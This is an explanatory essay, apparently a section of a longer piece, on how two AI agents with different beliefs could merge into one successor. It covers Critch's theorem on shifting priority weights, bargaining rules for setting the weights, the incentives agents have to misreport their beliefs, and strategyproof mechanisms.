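Wentworth and Lorell assume that John and David have the same beliefs about which offers they will get. They acknowledge that if the two disagree, there may be no probabilities for the vetoes that suit both. A simplified version of their example shows when this happens. Suppose John and David will get a single offer, either to swap a mushroom pizza for anchovy or to swap an anchovy pizza for pepperoni. If both give up their vetoes, John loses 1 unit of utility and David gains 2 from the anchovy offer, while John gains 2 and David loses 1 from the pepperoni offer.

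| John's probability for the anchovy offer | David's probability for it | John expects to gain | David expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 25% | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 20% | 80% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 20% | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When both agents think the anchovy offer is 25 per cent likely, David refuses the simple contract. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with randomisation. If David's veto lapses only a third of the time, each agent expects to gain 0.25.

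Disagreement can make the contract more attractive or rule it out. If John thinks the anchovy offer is 20 per cent likely and David thinks it is 80 per cent likely, each expects the other to give way more often, and each expects to gain 1.4. If their beliefs are swapped, each expects to give way more often himself. John will then sign only if David's veto lapses more than twice as often as his own, and David will sign only if the reverse is true, so no pair of probabilities satisfies both.

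Handing the decision to a single utility maximiser doesn't help. Since John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, its utility function would have to rank pepperoni above mushroom. It would then want to make at least one of the two exchanges, wherever it ranked anchovy. John loses if it makes only the anchovy exchange, David loses if it makes only the pepperoni exchange, and each of them expects to lose 0.4 if it makes both. They would rather keep their vetoes, and here the incomplete preferences don't lead them to turn down anything they both want.

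Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue their argument. This could work if John and David have something else to trade. Suppose that whoever gains from an exchange pays the other something worth 1.5 utils to both of them. Each then comes out 0.5 utils ahead whichever offer arrives, so their beliefs about the offers no longer matter. But once they can make payments, they will also want to bet on which offer will arrive, because each expects to win. A successor that placed those bets for them would be judging John's winnings by John's beliefs and David's by David's, since no single prior would justify both sides of the bet.

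So subagents with different priors can still face pressure to close the gaps, but closing them doesn't have to produce the kind of agent that Wentworth and Lorell expect. Alice and Bob could close every gap by having the successor rank options using a fixed weighted sum of their expectations. With equal weights, it would choose (27, 27), which scores 27, over (29, 18), which scores 23.5. But the successor must keep both priors to calculate these scores.

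## Can the successor keep both sets of beliefs?

A successor can keep both sets of beliefs if it uses Alice's to judge how well an option serves Alice, and Bob's to judge how well it serves Bob. But to avoid missing any deal that both of them would have preferred in advance, it must shift priority over time towards the one whose beliefs better predict its observations. Critch proved this in 2017. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) presents the proof more simply, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) adds an experiment.

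### Where the shifting weights come from

In Critch's model, the successor acts for a fixed number of steps. At each step it observes something and then acts, and it remembers everything it has seen and done. Alice and Bob can disagree about how the world works, how the successor's actions will change it and what the successor is likely to observe. They only have to agree on the number of steps and on which actions and observations are possible.

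The proof also assumes that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of the policy the successor will follow. It keeps Critch's earlier assumptions that Alice and Bob know each other's settled beliefs and that the successor can choose between policies at random before it starts.

The assumption about beliefs is the least realistic, at least for people. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Critch said that in his experience, people who seem to have reached a stable disagreement can always uncover some confusion or difference in information if they talk longer. He added that real agents change their minds by thinking, without new observations, and that the model doesn't handle this well.

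As with a shared prior, the set of attainable deals is convex, so every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob expect, each judging by their own prior:

w × (Alice's utility, expected by Alice) + (1 − w) × (Bob's utility, expected by Bob).

This sum ranks complete policies in advance. It doesn't yet specify what the successor should do partway through a policy, after seeing some evidence.

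Imagine that somebody tosses a hidden coin before anything else happens. With probability w it lands on Alice's side, and then the world works as Alice believes and only her utility counts. Otherwise the world works as Bob believes and only his utility counts. The successor never sees the coin. In this problem, the expected utility of any policy is the weighted sum above. A policy that is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob is therefore also the best policy for an ordinary Bayesian agent that faces the hidden coin.

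We know how such an agent behaves. It uses its observations to update its beliefs about the coin. If the observations so far had a probability of P₁ according to Alice and P₂ according to Bob, Bayes' rule puts the odds that the coin landed on Alice's side at wP₁ to (1 − w)P₂. At each step, the successor therefore chooses the action that maximises

w × P₁ × (Alice's utility, as she would now expect it) + (1 − w) × P₂ × (Bob's utility, as he would now expect it).

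The factors in front of the two expectations are the *priority weights*. They start at w and 1 − w, and each observation multiplies each weight by the probability that the corresponding agent gave to that observation. P₁ and P₂ are conditional on the successor's past actions, so neither agent gains weight by predicting what the successor will do.

If Alice and Bob give every observation the same probability, P₁ and P₂ are always equal, so the balance between the weights never changes and the result is Harsanyi's formula again. When their predictions differ, some control shifts to whichever of them gave a higher probability to what is actually observed.

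### The cake with shifting weights

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and, as before, Alice gives red a 90 per cent chance and Bob gives it 10 per cent. If the camera shows red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so Alice has 90 per cent of the total weight. The robot gives her the whole cake because her share of the weight is above two thirds. If the camera shows green, Bob gets the whole cake for the same reason. Each expects 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from sharing.

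The starting weights don't have to be equal for this to happen. The next table shows what the robot does for every starting weight, leaving out ties at the boundaries.

| Alice's starting weight | If the tint is red | If the tint is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Bob gets it all | Bob gets it all | 0 | 30 |
| 5% to 18% | They share | Bob gets it all | 18 | 29 |
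| 18% to 82% | Alice gets it all | Bob gets it all | 27 | 27 |
| 82% to 95% | Alice gets it all | They share | 29 | 18 |
| Above 95% | Alice gets it all | Alice gets it all | 30 | 0 |

The unanimity successor had no preference among the three middle rows. Here, the starting weight determines which of them the robot chooses.

A robot that keeps its weights fixed after it sees the tint cannot give both agents an expected 27. It faces the same three divisions of the cake whatever the colour, so it chooses among them as it did when Alice and Bob shared a prior. Either it always splits the cake and both expect 20, or it always gives everything to one of them and the other expects 0. If Alice's weight is exactly one third, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score equally, so the robot could use the tint to choose between them. But it would still never give Alice more than half, so she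 would expect at most 20. Likewise, if Alice's weight is exactly two thirds, Bob would expect at most 20.

Shifting the weights is consistent with ranking complete plans by a fixed weighted sum of expectations. With equal weights, that sum favours the plan worth (27, 27) over the even split. If the robot went back to equal weights after it saw a red tint, it would abandon that plan and cut the cake in half. By shifting its weights, it keeps to the plan that was best at the start.

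In the safe example, the successor only needs to keep both priors, because it must decide before any evidence arrives. With equal weights, it values trying both combinations at 2.7 and trying neither at 2, so it tries both. The result then changes the weights. If Alice's combination opens the safe and Bob had given it no chance of working, his priority weight falls to zero and can never recover. From then on, the successor serves only Alice, even when using whatever Bob contributed to the merger. Bob could accept this in advance because he was certain it would never happen.

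Critch describes the successor as a device for settling bets. Critch and Russell point out that people can bet on facts that affect nothing else they do, such as whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Once Alice and Bob have staked $100 on the year, the answer matters to whoever is holding the money. The tint works the same way, since neither of them cares what colour the cake is. Any observation they predict differently can change the weights, however irrelevant it is to their goals.

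### A test on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues tested the idea in FrozenLake, a simulated grid on which an agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. In the slippery version, each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighbouring square it wasn't aiming for. The agent served two people. One wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed the ice wasn't slippery, while the other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery. The researchers computed the agent's policy with a standard approximation method, using 331 sample points for its belief about which person's outlook was correct.

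On ice that wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. By the ninth frame, it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned towards goal 1. The first person gave each of those moves a probability of 1 and the second gave it 0.8, so after eight moves the ratio of the first person's weight to the second's had grown about sixfold. If the weights had started equal, the first person would then have had 86 per cent of the total. On slippery ice, the first move went wrong. The first person had considered this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2.

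People who expect to lose may try to end the cooperation, so the researchers also examined how the losing side would see its prospects along the way. At each point on the agent's path, they ran 100 simulations of what would happen next if the loser's beliefs were correct. On the ice that wasn't slippery, the second person's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. On the slippery ice, the first person could see after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1.

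A person who loses the bets might then want to take back control. Critch and Russell accept that their approach makes contracts more attractive only if people will still honour them after the bets are settled. They leave to future work the case in which people keep some control over the system. After a complete merger, the loser cannot back out.

The experiment confirms that one can compute such a policy and that it behaves as the theorem predicts, though neither was ever much in doubt. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, one reviewer wanted further experiments, including some in which the agent couldn't see its whole situation, since the theory covers that case and the grid experiment doesn't. Another objected to the term "reinforcement learning" because the agent calculates its policy from models it already has and doesn't learn from rewards. Two reviewers doubted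 that people could state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work. One of them also thought that people often prefer a fair arrangement to a Pareto optimal one that favours somebody else.

One reviewer liked that the method seems to discourage cheating, because an agent that reports a bad model of the world will lose weight. The cake example shows that this isn't always true. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice pretends to think that red is only 50 per cent likely. A red tint then raises her weight to 83 per cent, and she still gets the whole cake. A green tint lowers it only to 36 per cent, so the robot splits the cake instead of giving it all to Bob. Alice therefore gains by hiding how confident she is. By her real beliefs, she expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob expects only 18.

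### Is the successor still Bayesian?

In the imaginary problem with the hidden coin, the successor is an ordinary Bayesian agent. It has a single utility function and a single prior, which includes the chance that the coin favours Alice, and it updates by Bayes' rule. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem assumes that the successor gives an outcome the same value in every state, whereas here the value of giving Alice the cake depends on how the coin landed.

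The coin is a fiction, which Critch describes as linking "is" and "ought". In this fiction, either the world works as Alice believes and her goals are the right ones to pursue, or it works as Bob believes and his are. Neither of them thinks this, and evidence about the tint changes their beliefs but not their goals. Critch notes that mixing facts and values in this way usually counts as a mistake. But he speculates that someone who was unconsciously balancing several outlooks might experience a shift between them as finding the answer to a moral question.

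The successor's forecasts are also a poor guide to its choices. If asked how likely a red tint was, it could average over the coin and answer 50 per cent. A successor with an averaged prior would give the same answer but, unlike the first, would split the cake.

We can do without the coin if we treat probability as a degree of caring. Suppose Alice and Bob both say that red and green are equally likely, but Alice acts as though everything matters nine times as much if the tint is red. She values a whole cake at 54 if the tint is red and at 6 if it is green. A promise of the whole cake on red is then worth 0.5 × 54 = 27 to her, as before. She makes the same choices as an Alice who always values the cake at 30 and thinks that red is 90 per cent likely. We can redescribe Bob's outlook in the same way, with everything mattering more to him if the tint is green.

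Alice and Bob now formally have the same prior, so the successor can add their rewritten utilities with fixed, equal weights. If the tint is red, giving Alice the whole cake is worth 54. Splitting it is worth 36 to Alice and 4 to Bob, a total of 40, so the successor gives Alice the whole cake. This is the earlier successor with state-dependent utilities, and it makes the same choices as the one with shifting weights.

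The rewriting even works for events that one agent considers impossible. If Bob is certain that Alice's combination won't open the safe, we can describe him as not caring what happens if it does. The successor can do whatever Alice wants in that case.

However, the rewriting preserves only the agents' choices. It misrepresents what they expect to see and makes the loser's position look better than it is. If Bob cared little about a world with a red tint, he would have given up something of little value to him. But in the example he wants the cake just as much whatever the tint is, and he loses it because he was wrong about the camera.

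### How fast can control move?

The cake involves only one observation, but a successor might make thousands. Suppose it watches a long series of events that either happen or don't. Alice thinks that each has a 60 per cent chance of happening, Bob thinks that the chance is 50 per cent, and Alice is right. Each time an event happens, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Each time one doesn't happen, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The natural logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

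0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.02

per observation. The table assumes that the weights start out equal and that exactly 60 per cent of the events happen.

| Observations | Logarithm of the ratio | Alice's weight compared with Bob's | Bob's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.2 to 1 | 45% |
| 100 | 2 | 7.5 to 1 | 12% |
| 300 | 6 | 420 to 1 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 20 | About 560 million to 1 | Less than a millionth of 1% |

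After 1,000 observations, luck typically moves the logarithm by only about 6 in either direction. Even with that much luck in Bob's favor, Alice's weight would be more than a million times his.

Bob may stop benefiting long before then. If the successor had a new cake to divide after every observation, Bob would get nothing once Alice's weight was more than twice his. At the average rate, Alice's weight would reach that point after about 35 observations.

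Control gradually moves to the agent whose beliefs are closer to the truth, even if those beliefs are wrong. The dividing line in this example is about 55 per cent. If the events happened 54 per cent of the time, both agents would be wrong, but control would move to Bob.

Economists had already found a similar pattern in markets. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley study traders who hold different beliefs about a series of random events. In their model, a Pareto optimal allocation also maximises a weighted sum of the traders' expected utilities, each based on that trader's own beliefs. The conditions for the maximum multiply each trader's weight by the probability the trader gave to the events so far. In their main example, the traders are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Their shares of total wealth then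 change exactly as a Bayesian's probabilities for rival hypotheses would. If only one trader has correct beliefs, that trader eventually owns almost all the wealth.

Critch told Filan he thought nobody had proved his theorem earlier because researchers had rarely combined the study of sequential decisions with the study of disagreement. The work on markets suggests that the central idea is older than the theorem. Critch's version extends the idea to a single agent that acts for everyone and whose actions can affect what it later observes.

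In the market model, a more patient agent can also outlast a more accurate one. Suppose that, in the example above, Alice values each period 5 per cent less than the one before, while Bob values each only 2 per cent less. Bob would then outlast Alice, even though her forecasts are correct and his are not, because she keeps trading future consumption for present consumption. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that in any Pareto optimal allocation, patience and beliefs alone determine who survives in the long run.

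They also find that Bayesians who can learn the truth do better in the market than those who can't, and that among those who can, the ones with less to learn do better. The Bob in the table never learns, because he is certain that the chance is 50 per cent each time. If he started out thinking that every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, he would soon forecast almost as well as Alice. After 1,000 observations, her weight would be about 26 times his, and after that the ratio would grow only with the square root of the number of observations.

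Some disagreements do even less damage. In the case where Alice and Bob each started with nine-to-one odds on a different camera filter, enough photographs would bring their predictions together, and the weights would then stop changing. If the weights started equal, neither agent could end up with more than nine times the other's weight. An agent loses the most weight when it is confident, wrong and unable to learn.

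### Critch's warning

Critch doesn't recommend building a successor like this. He told Filan that the theorem describes what Pareto optimality requires, and that he regards it partly as a negative result because the shifting weights can lead to bad outcomes.

Critch and Russell are interested in Pareto optimality because it makes people more likely to cooperate. If a plan could be improved for one side without making the other worse off, someone may needlessly reject it because they expect to do better without a deal. For example, if Alice and Bob each expected to get 24 from a scramble for the cake, both would turn down a robot that always shared it but accept one that let the cake's tint decide who got it. Critch and Russell's concern is with two countries that must either share a powerful AI system or race to build rival ones. If they can't agree on a policy for a shared system, the resulting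 arms race may leave both less time to make their systems safe.

False beliefs can make a harmful deal look attractive. Critch's example was his interview with Filan, which they were recording with software that he assumed was careful with people's data. If Filan had known that the company had no respect for privacy, Critch would have agreed to take part because of his mistake, and he would have suffered for it. The theorem's successor settles a small bet like this at every step for as long as it runs, and the worse predictor's weight keeps falling. When Filan asked how the research might make the world worse, Critch imagined somebody simply applying the formula. Everyone involved would agree because the deal looked excellent by their own beliefs, and some would be badly hurt.

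Filan suggested that people already tolerate institutions that reward knowledge, such as the stock market. Critch was reluctant to assume that they do, citing the Occupy Wall Street protests and saying that the market gives a lot of resources to institutions that are good at predicting it. Filan replied that an investor who knows very little can still do reasonably well by buying an index fund. In a merger of two agents, Bob has no equivalent option. To keep his weight steady, he would have to assign each observation the average of his and Alice's probabilities, weighted by their current priorities. Because that average includes his own probability, his probability can equal it only if Alice's does too.

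*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) takes the economic case against this kind of betting further. It proves that if two people's beliefs differ, an allocation that gives both of them something to consume and is Pareto optimal by their beliefs cannot also be Pareto optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. In one example, two people with logarithmic utility put the chance of an event at 60 and 40 per cent. If they bet, whoever turns out to be right gets 60 per cent of the goods. Both would have higher expected utility with an even split if the true chance were between about 45 and 55 per cent.

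The cake example shows the same thing. If Alice is right that red is 90 per cent likely, allocating the cake by tint gives her 27 on average and Bob 3. A robot that ignored the tint could split the cake three times in ten and otherwise give it all to Alice. She would still get 27 on average, but Bob would get 6. Bob has no reason to ask for this in advance, because by his own beliefs it would cut his average from 27 to 6.

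### What would a guarantee cost?

Alice and Bob could limit how much control the worse predictor loses, for example by setting a minimum for each priority weight. In the cake example, a minimum of 20 per cent would make no difference. After a red tint, it would raise Bob's weight from 10 to 20 per cent, but he needs at least a third to get any cake. If the minimum were just above a third, the robot would share the cake whatever the tint, but each of them would expect 20 utils in advance instead of 27.

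They could make a more gradual trade-off by giving the loser a chance of some cake. Suppose the robot splits the cake with probability q whatever the tint, and otherwise gives it all to the agent that the tint favours. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × (30 − 10q) + 0.1 × 20q = 27 − 7q.

| Chance that the robot splits the cake | Loser's average utility | What each expects in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 27 |
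| 25% | 5 | 25.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 23.5 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 |

Each util they guarantee to the loser therefore lowers the expected utility of each of them by 0.35 utils. All four arrangements are still worth more than the 12 utils they expect from a scramble.

A minimum weight works better if the successor can divide resources as finely as it likes and each agent has logarithmic utility. The successor then gives each agent a share equal to its priority weight, so a minimum weight of 20 per cent guarantees 20 per cent of the resources. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and disagree about a single observation as much as they do about the tint. The minimum doubles the loser's share from 10 to 20 per cent. Before the observation, each agent would consider the minimum as bad as losing 3.6 per cent of its resources whatever happened, and an even split as bad as losing 31 per cent. A modest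 guarantee can leave each agent only slightly worse off in expectation if extra resources matter much less to an agent that already has a lot.

Alice and Bob could also keep the weights fixed whatever the successor observes. The successor would still judge each agent's interests by that agent's beliefs, so it would try both combinations on the safe, but it would always split the cake. However, its preferences would change over time. Before it saw the tint, it would want to commit to the plan worth (27, 27), and afterward it would want to split the cake. Alice and Bob would have to prevent it from committing to that plan.

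Limits on betting protect poor predictors in markets. Blume and Easley find that accurate beliefs no longer guarantee survival when people can't trade on every possible event. Coury shows that a range of beliefs can survive in such markets, including some that never come to match the truth. Whether restrictions are better depends on the true probabilities, which regulators don't know either, so Blume, Cogley and colleagues use simulations to look for restrictions that would help across a wide range of possible truths.

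Alice and Bob have no reason of their own to ask for such protection, because each has already allowed for the chance of being wrong about the tint, and every guarantee in the table lowers the payoff both of them expect. The request would have to come from someone who doesn't fully trust either prior, such as the people the two AIs are merging for.

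## How would the agents bargain over their weights?

A successor that keeps both priors needs a pair of starting weights, and Alice and Bob want different ones. If either had 90 per cent of the weight, that agent would expect 29 from the cake and the other would expect 18. Neither will accept less than their fallback, so the fallbacks limit which weights they can agree on.

When the fallbacks are equal, an obvious deal is (27, 27), where the first number is Alice's expected utility and the second is Bob's. The bargaining is harder if Alice is stronger and expects 25 from a scramble for the cake, while Bob expects 10.

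### What is there to bargain over?

If Alice and Bob chose a successor with a compromise prior, they could bargain over the credence weights. In the cake example, this bargaining would make no difference, because the robot acts after the camera has shown it the tint, so it knows the tint whatever prior it started with. A whole cake is worth the same on red as on green, so the robot's choice no longer depends on the prior. Bob could give Alice's prior all the credence weight without changing how the robot divides the cake.

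The weights on the utility functions do affect the outcome, but they lead to only three results: (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). Lotteries between the resulting robots don't help. An even chance of the robot that gives Alice everything and the one that splits the cake is worth (25, 10), the same as the scramble. Every other lottery is worse than the scramble for at least one party.

A robot that was exactly indifferent could still use the tint to break the tie. Giving Alice the whole cake on red and splitting it on green would be worth (29, 18), but the slightest error in the weight would make the robot ignore the tint again.

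Starting priority weights give the agents much more to bargain over, because they apply to each agent's whole outlook. As the weights vary, the robot's policies are worth (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) or (0, 30) to the two agents. These are the corners of the frontier, the line of Pareto optimal deals, and lotteries between neighbouring corners fill in the edges. Both agents do better at (29, 18) and (27, 27) than in the scramble, but they disagree about which of the two is better.

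### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known way to settle such a dispute in 1950. Each agent's gain from a deal is what it would get minus its fallback, and the agents choose the deal with the largest product of their two gains. Nash proved that only this rule meets four requirements. The deal must lie on the frontier. If the agents are in identical positions, they must gain equally. Rescaling an agent's utilities must not change the deal. Removing options that the agents would not have chosen must not change it either.

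These requirements apply only to pairs of numbers, so it makes no difference that Alice's and Bob's numbers come from different priors.

At (29, 18), Alice gains 4 over her fallback and Bob gains 8, so the product is 32. At (27, 27), they gain 2 and 17, and the product is 34. A lottery between the two does better than either. If q is the chance of (29, 18), the product is

(2 + 2q)(17 − 9q) = 34 + 16q − 18q²,

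which is largest when q is 4/9. Alice then expects about 27.9 and Bob expects 23, and the product is about 37.6.

Both policies give Alice the whole cake if the tint is red. If it is green, one splits the cake and the other gives it all to Bob. So the robot needs to draw a random number only if it sees green, and it then splits the cake with probability 4/9.

The agents find the deal first, then work out which starting weights produce this robot. Along the edge between the two corners, Bob loses 4.5 utils for each util Alice gains. A weighted sum treats all the points on the edge as equally good only if Alice's weight is 4.5 times Bob's, so the weights must be 9/11 for Alice and 2/11 for Bob. In general, the weights that go with a Nash deal are inversely proportional to the agents' gains. Here Alice gains 2.9 utils and Bob gains 13, so her weight is 4.5 times his.

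But these weights alone do not produce the deal. A robot with weights of 9/11 and 2/11 is indifferent among (29, 18), (27, 27) and every lottery between them. The tie arises when the tint is green, because Alice's share of the weight then falls to one third and splitting the cake scores 20, the same as giving it all to Bob. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem of his approach. All the points on a flat stretch of the frontier score equally well under the weights, and some may be worse for one of the players than the fallback. He suggests adjusting the players' utility functions very slightly to curve the frontier, so that only one point would be best for each pair of weights.

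Alice and Bob could also write the lottery into the agreement, since an indifferent robot has no reason to disobey. They could instead hold the lottery themselves before they build anything. With probability 4/9, they would build a robot that starts with 85 per cent of the weight on Alice, and otherwise one that starts with 80 per cent on her. The first robot's policy is worth 29 to Alice and 18 to Bob, and the second's is worth 27 to each. Neither robot is indifferent about what it does.

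### Other ways to divide the gains

Nash's rule does not account for the most each agent could get. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a rule that gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain over its fallback. Alice could get up to about 29.4 if Bob got only his fallback of 10, and Bob could get up to about 27.4 if Alice got only her fallback of 25. Their largest possible gains are therefore about 4.4 and 17.4. Each agent receives about 69 per cent of its largest gain, which leads to (28.1, 22.1).

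A simpler rule would give both agents the same gain in utils. The next table compares the robots these rules produce with one that starts with equal weights. All four robots give Alice the whole cake if the tint is red.

| Rule | Alice expects | Bob expects | What happens if the tint is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal starting weights | 27 | 27 | Bob gets it all |
| Nash | 27.9 | 23 | 44% chance of a split, otherwise Bob gets it all |
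| Kalai and Smorodinsky | 28.1 | 22.1 | 54% chance of a split, otherwise Bob gets it all |
| Equal gains | 29.2 | 14.2 | 79% chance of a split, otherwise Alice gets it all |

Although it looks fair, the equal-gains rule makes sense only if Alice and Bob can compare their utils. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky deals don't depend on the units each agent uses, which is an advantage for two AIs with no common scale.

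The fallbacks can be inconsistent too, since each agent estimates its own. Suppose Bob also expected 25 from a scramble. The cake produces at most 40 utils in total, so Alice and Bob cannot both be right. They would still merge, because both prefer (27, 27). If each expected 28, no deal would satisfy them both. With a shared prior about the tint, the best equal deal is worth only 20 to each, so they would not merge if each expected more than 20 from a scramble. Their disagreement about the tint makes the merger look better to both, which can make up for some overconfidence about the scramble.

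### Tossing a coin before the merger

The agents need lotteries when their goals are all-or-nothing. In the post that introduced the safe, Dai also describes one AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn it into staples. Each gets 1 util if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and they could both fail by fighting a destructive war or by converting half the universe each.

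Suppose a successor would have a 95 per cent chance of success if it pursued paperclips and a 90 per cent chance if it pursued staples. With equal weights on the two utility functions, it will always choose paperclips, and the staple AI will refuse to merge. Raising the staple AI's weight makes no difference until it reaches about 51.4 per cent. Above that, the successor always chooses staples and the paperclip AI refuses. At exactly that weight the successor is indifferent between the two, but the AIs would have to know the successor's chances of success precisely to find the weight.

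Dai traces the problem to standard decision theory, in which a lottery can never be better than its best prize. Yet an even chance of paperclips or staples might be the only option both AIs would accept.

They can get around this by tossing the coin before they merge. The successor then pursues only the winner's goal, so it never has to want a lottery. With a fair coin, the paperclip AI has a 47.5 per cent chance of success and the staple AI has a 45 per cent chance. Dai thought each AI should insist on a chance close to 50 per cent. That makes sense for two evenly matched AIs that expect a war to do little damage, but in other cases the minimum each should accept depends on its chance of success without a deal. If a war would leave each AI with a 30 per cent chance, both will accept any coin that picks paperclips between 32 and 67 per cent of the time. Under Nash's rule, the coin would pick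 paperclips about 49 per cent of the time, which is the middle of that range.

If the two AIs instead disagree about an event that the successor will observe, they can both do better than by flipping a coin. Suppose the paperclip AI is 90 per cent sure that a camera will show red, and the staple AI is 90 per cent sure that it will show green. They could agree to make paperclips on red and staples on green. The paperclip AI would expect an 85.5 per cent chance of success, and the staple AI would expect 81 per cent. A successor that starts with equal priority weights will follow this plan without being told to, because after seeing either colour it puts 90 per cent of the weight on the goal assigned to that colour.

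### Paying for information

All these calculations treat the agents' beliefs as fixed. Critch points out that this is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't. She might want to give up some of her priority weight in return for what he knows, since better beliefs would help her choose a better policy.

He suggests that each player could state its belief as a function of the other's, and they could then look for a stable pair of beliefs. For example, Alice might say that she will settle halfway between her own 90 per cent for red and whatever Bob ends up believing, and Bob might do the same starting from his 10 per cent. The only pair that satisfies both statements is about 63 per cent for Alice and 37 per cent for Bob. Other statements may allow several stable pairs. If each promised to adopt the other's view, they could agree on any number, and Critch leaves open how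 they should choose.

Alice and Bob would also have difficulty agreeing on what she should give him for his information. She can't judge what it is worth until she has it, and by then she has no need to give him anything. Bob also has a reason to exaggerate how much he knows.

### Profitable lies

An agent can lie about its prior, its values or its fallback. When the starting weights were fixed and equal, Alice gained by pretending to think that red was only 50 per cent likely. Bargaining doesn't solve this problem, even though it makes the weights depend on what both agents report.

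With fallbacks of 12 each, as before, honest reports lead to (27, 27). If Alice instead says that red is 50 per cent likely, the policy that gives her the cake on red and Bob the cake on green appears to be worth only 15 to her. She seems to gain just 3 from it while Bob gains 15, so Nash's rule compensates her by having the robot split the cake with a probability of about 68 per cent if the tint is green. By her real beliefs, Alice then expects 28.4, while Bob's expectation drops to 20.9.

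Bob can do the same by hiding how confident he is in green. The table shows the outcome of each case, listing Alice's real expectation first.

| | Bob is honest | Bob claims 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 20.9, 28.4 |
| Alice claims 50% | 28.4, 20.9 | 20, 20 |

If both lie, they appear to agree about the tint, so there is nothing left to bet on and the robot always splits the cake. Each then does slightly worse than if they had told the truth while the other lied. So each wants to lie only if they expect the other to tell the truth. Small lies don't help, because any claim above about 72 per cent leaves the deal at (27, 27).

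In Critch's example of a lie, Alice may exaggerate her fallback, which is what she expects from a scramble, so that Bob gives her more weight. In the cake example, this has no effect until she claims more than about 23.7. If she claims 25, the deal moves to (27.7, 24), and if she claims 29, it moves to (29.2, 15). If she claims more than 29.3, no deal can give her that much and still leave Bob with his fallback of 12, so the negotiations fail.

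An agent can also gain by lying about its values. Suppose Alice and Bob share a prior, so honest bargaining leads to an even split. If Alice claims that half a cake is worth only 15 to her, Nash's rule gives her the whole cake one time in ten and half of it otherwise. Her true expected value is then 21, and Bob's is 18.

### Rules that make honesty safe

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules that give people no reason to lie. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. When the alternatives are all sure outcomes, a strategyproof voting rule that can select any of three or more alternatives must make one person a dictator (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem).

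Under uncertainty, the rule has more freedom because it can put different agents in charge in different states. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, study rules under which agents report their beliefs and values. They find that when every act is available, a strategyproof rule that selects any act everyone considers best must choose some agent's favourite outcome in each state. Sprumont (2016), in *Strategy-proof choice of acts*, reached a similar result for two agents, requiring the outcome to be efficient in every state.

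A rule of this kind can never split the cake, because half a cake is nobody's favourite. It could let Alice pick a colour and give Bob the other. Alice has no reason to lie, since she names the colour she thinks more likely, and Bob reports nothing. With their usual priors, each expects 27. But if Bob agreed with Alice that red was 90 per cent likely, she would still pick red and he would expect only 3, so he would never have accepted the rule.

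The theorem is this strict because it requires a rule that works for any values the agents might have, but Alice and Bob already know that each wants as much cake as possible. They could agree to split the cake evenly unless both say they would prefer to give it all to Alice on red and to Bob on green. Neither gains by lying, because a false yes risks a deal the liar doesn't want and a false no can only block one the liar wants. With their usual priors, both say yes and expect 27. If both thought red was 90 per cent likely, Bob would say no and they would split the cake evenly.

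This rule is safe because its terms don't depend on how confident the agents say they are, but that also makes it miss some deals. If Alice really thought red was only 60 per cent likely, the tint deal would be worth 18 to her and she would reject it. A fair coin toss between that deal and one that instead splits the cake on green would be worth 22 to her and 22.5 to Bob, so both would prefer it to splitting the cake whatever the tint. But offering such terms would require asking Alice for her probability, and she could then gain by misstating it.

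Bargaining over weights also assumes that the agents can foresee what the weights will lead to. Over a long period they probably can't, so they might prefer to bargain over a procedure for making decisions. In the best-known procedure, one agent cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece. This doesn't depend on honest reports, and it works for cakes that nobody thought of in advance. However, it gives Alice and Bob only 20 each, because it leaves out the bet on the tint. A procedure for agents with different priors would also have to let them stake some of their influence on their predictions. Alice and Bob could place side bets with each other instead, but only if they kept something out of the merger to stake.

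### Before or after the facts are in?

Timing can decide whether the agents merge at all. With fallbacks of 25 and 10, Nash's rule gives Alice 27.9 and Bob 23 if they sign before the camera shows the tint. Their whole gain comes from betting on the tint, so they lose it if they wait until both can see the result. By then they no longer disagree about anything that matters. The possible deals are the same as with a compromise prior, and none of them is better for both than the scramble.

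Both agents therefore want to sign before the news arrives. But if Bob has secretly looked at the camera and seen green, he will be especially eager to sign, so Alice should be suspicious if he is in a hurry. Critch's assumption that the players know each other's settled beliefs rules out this problem.

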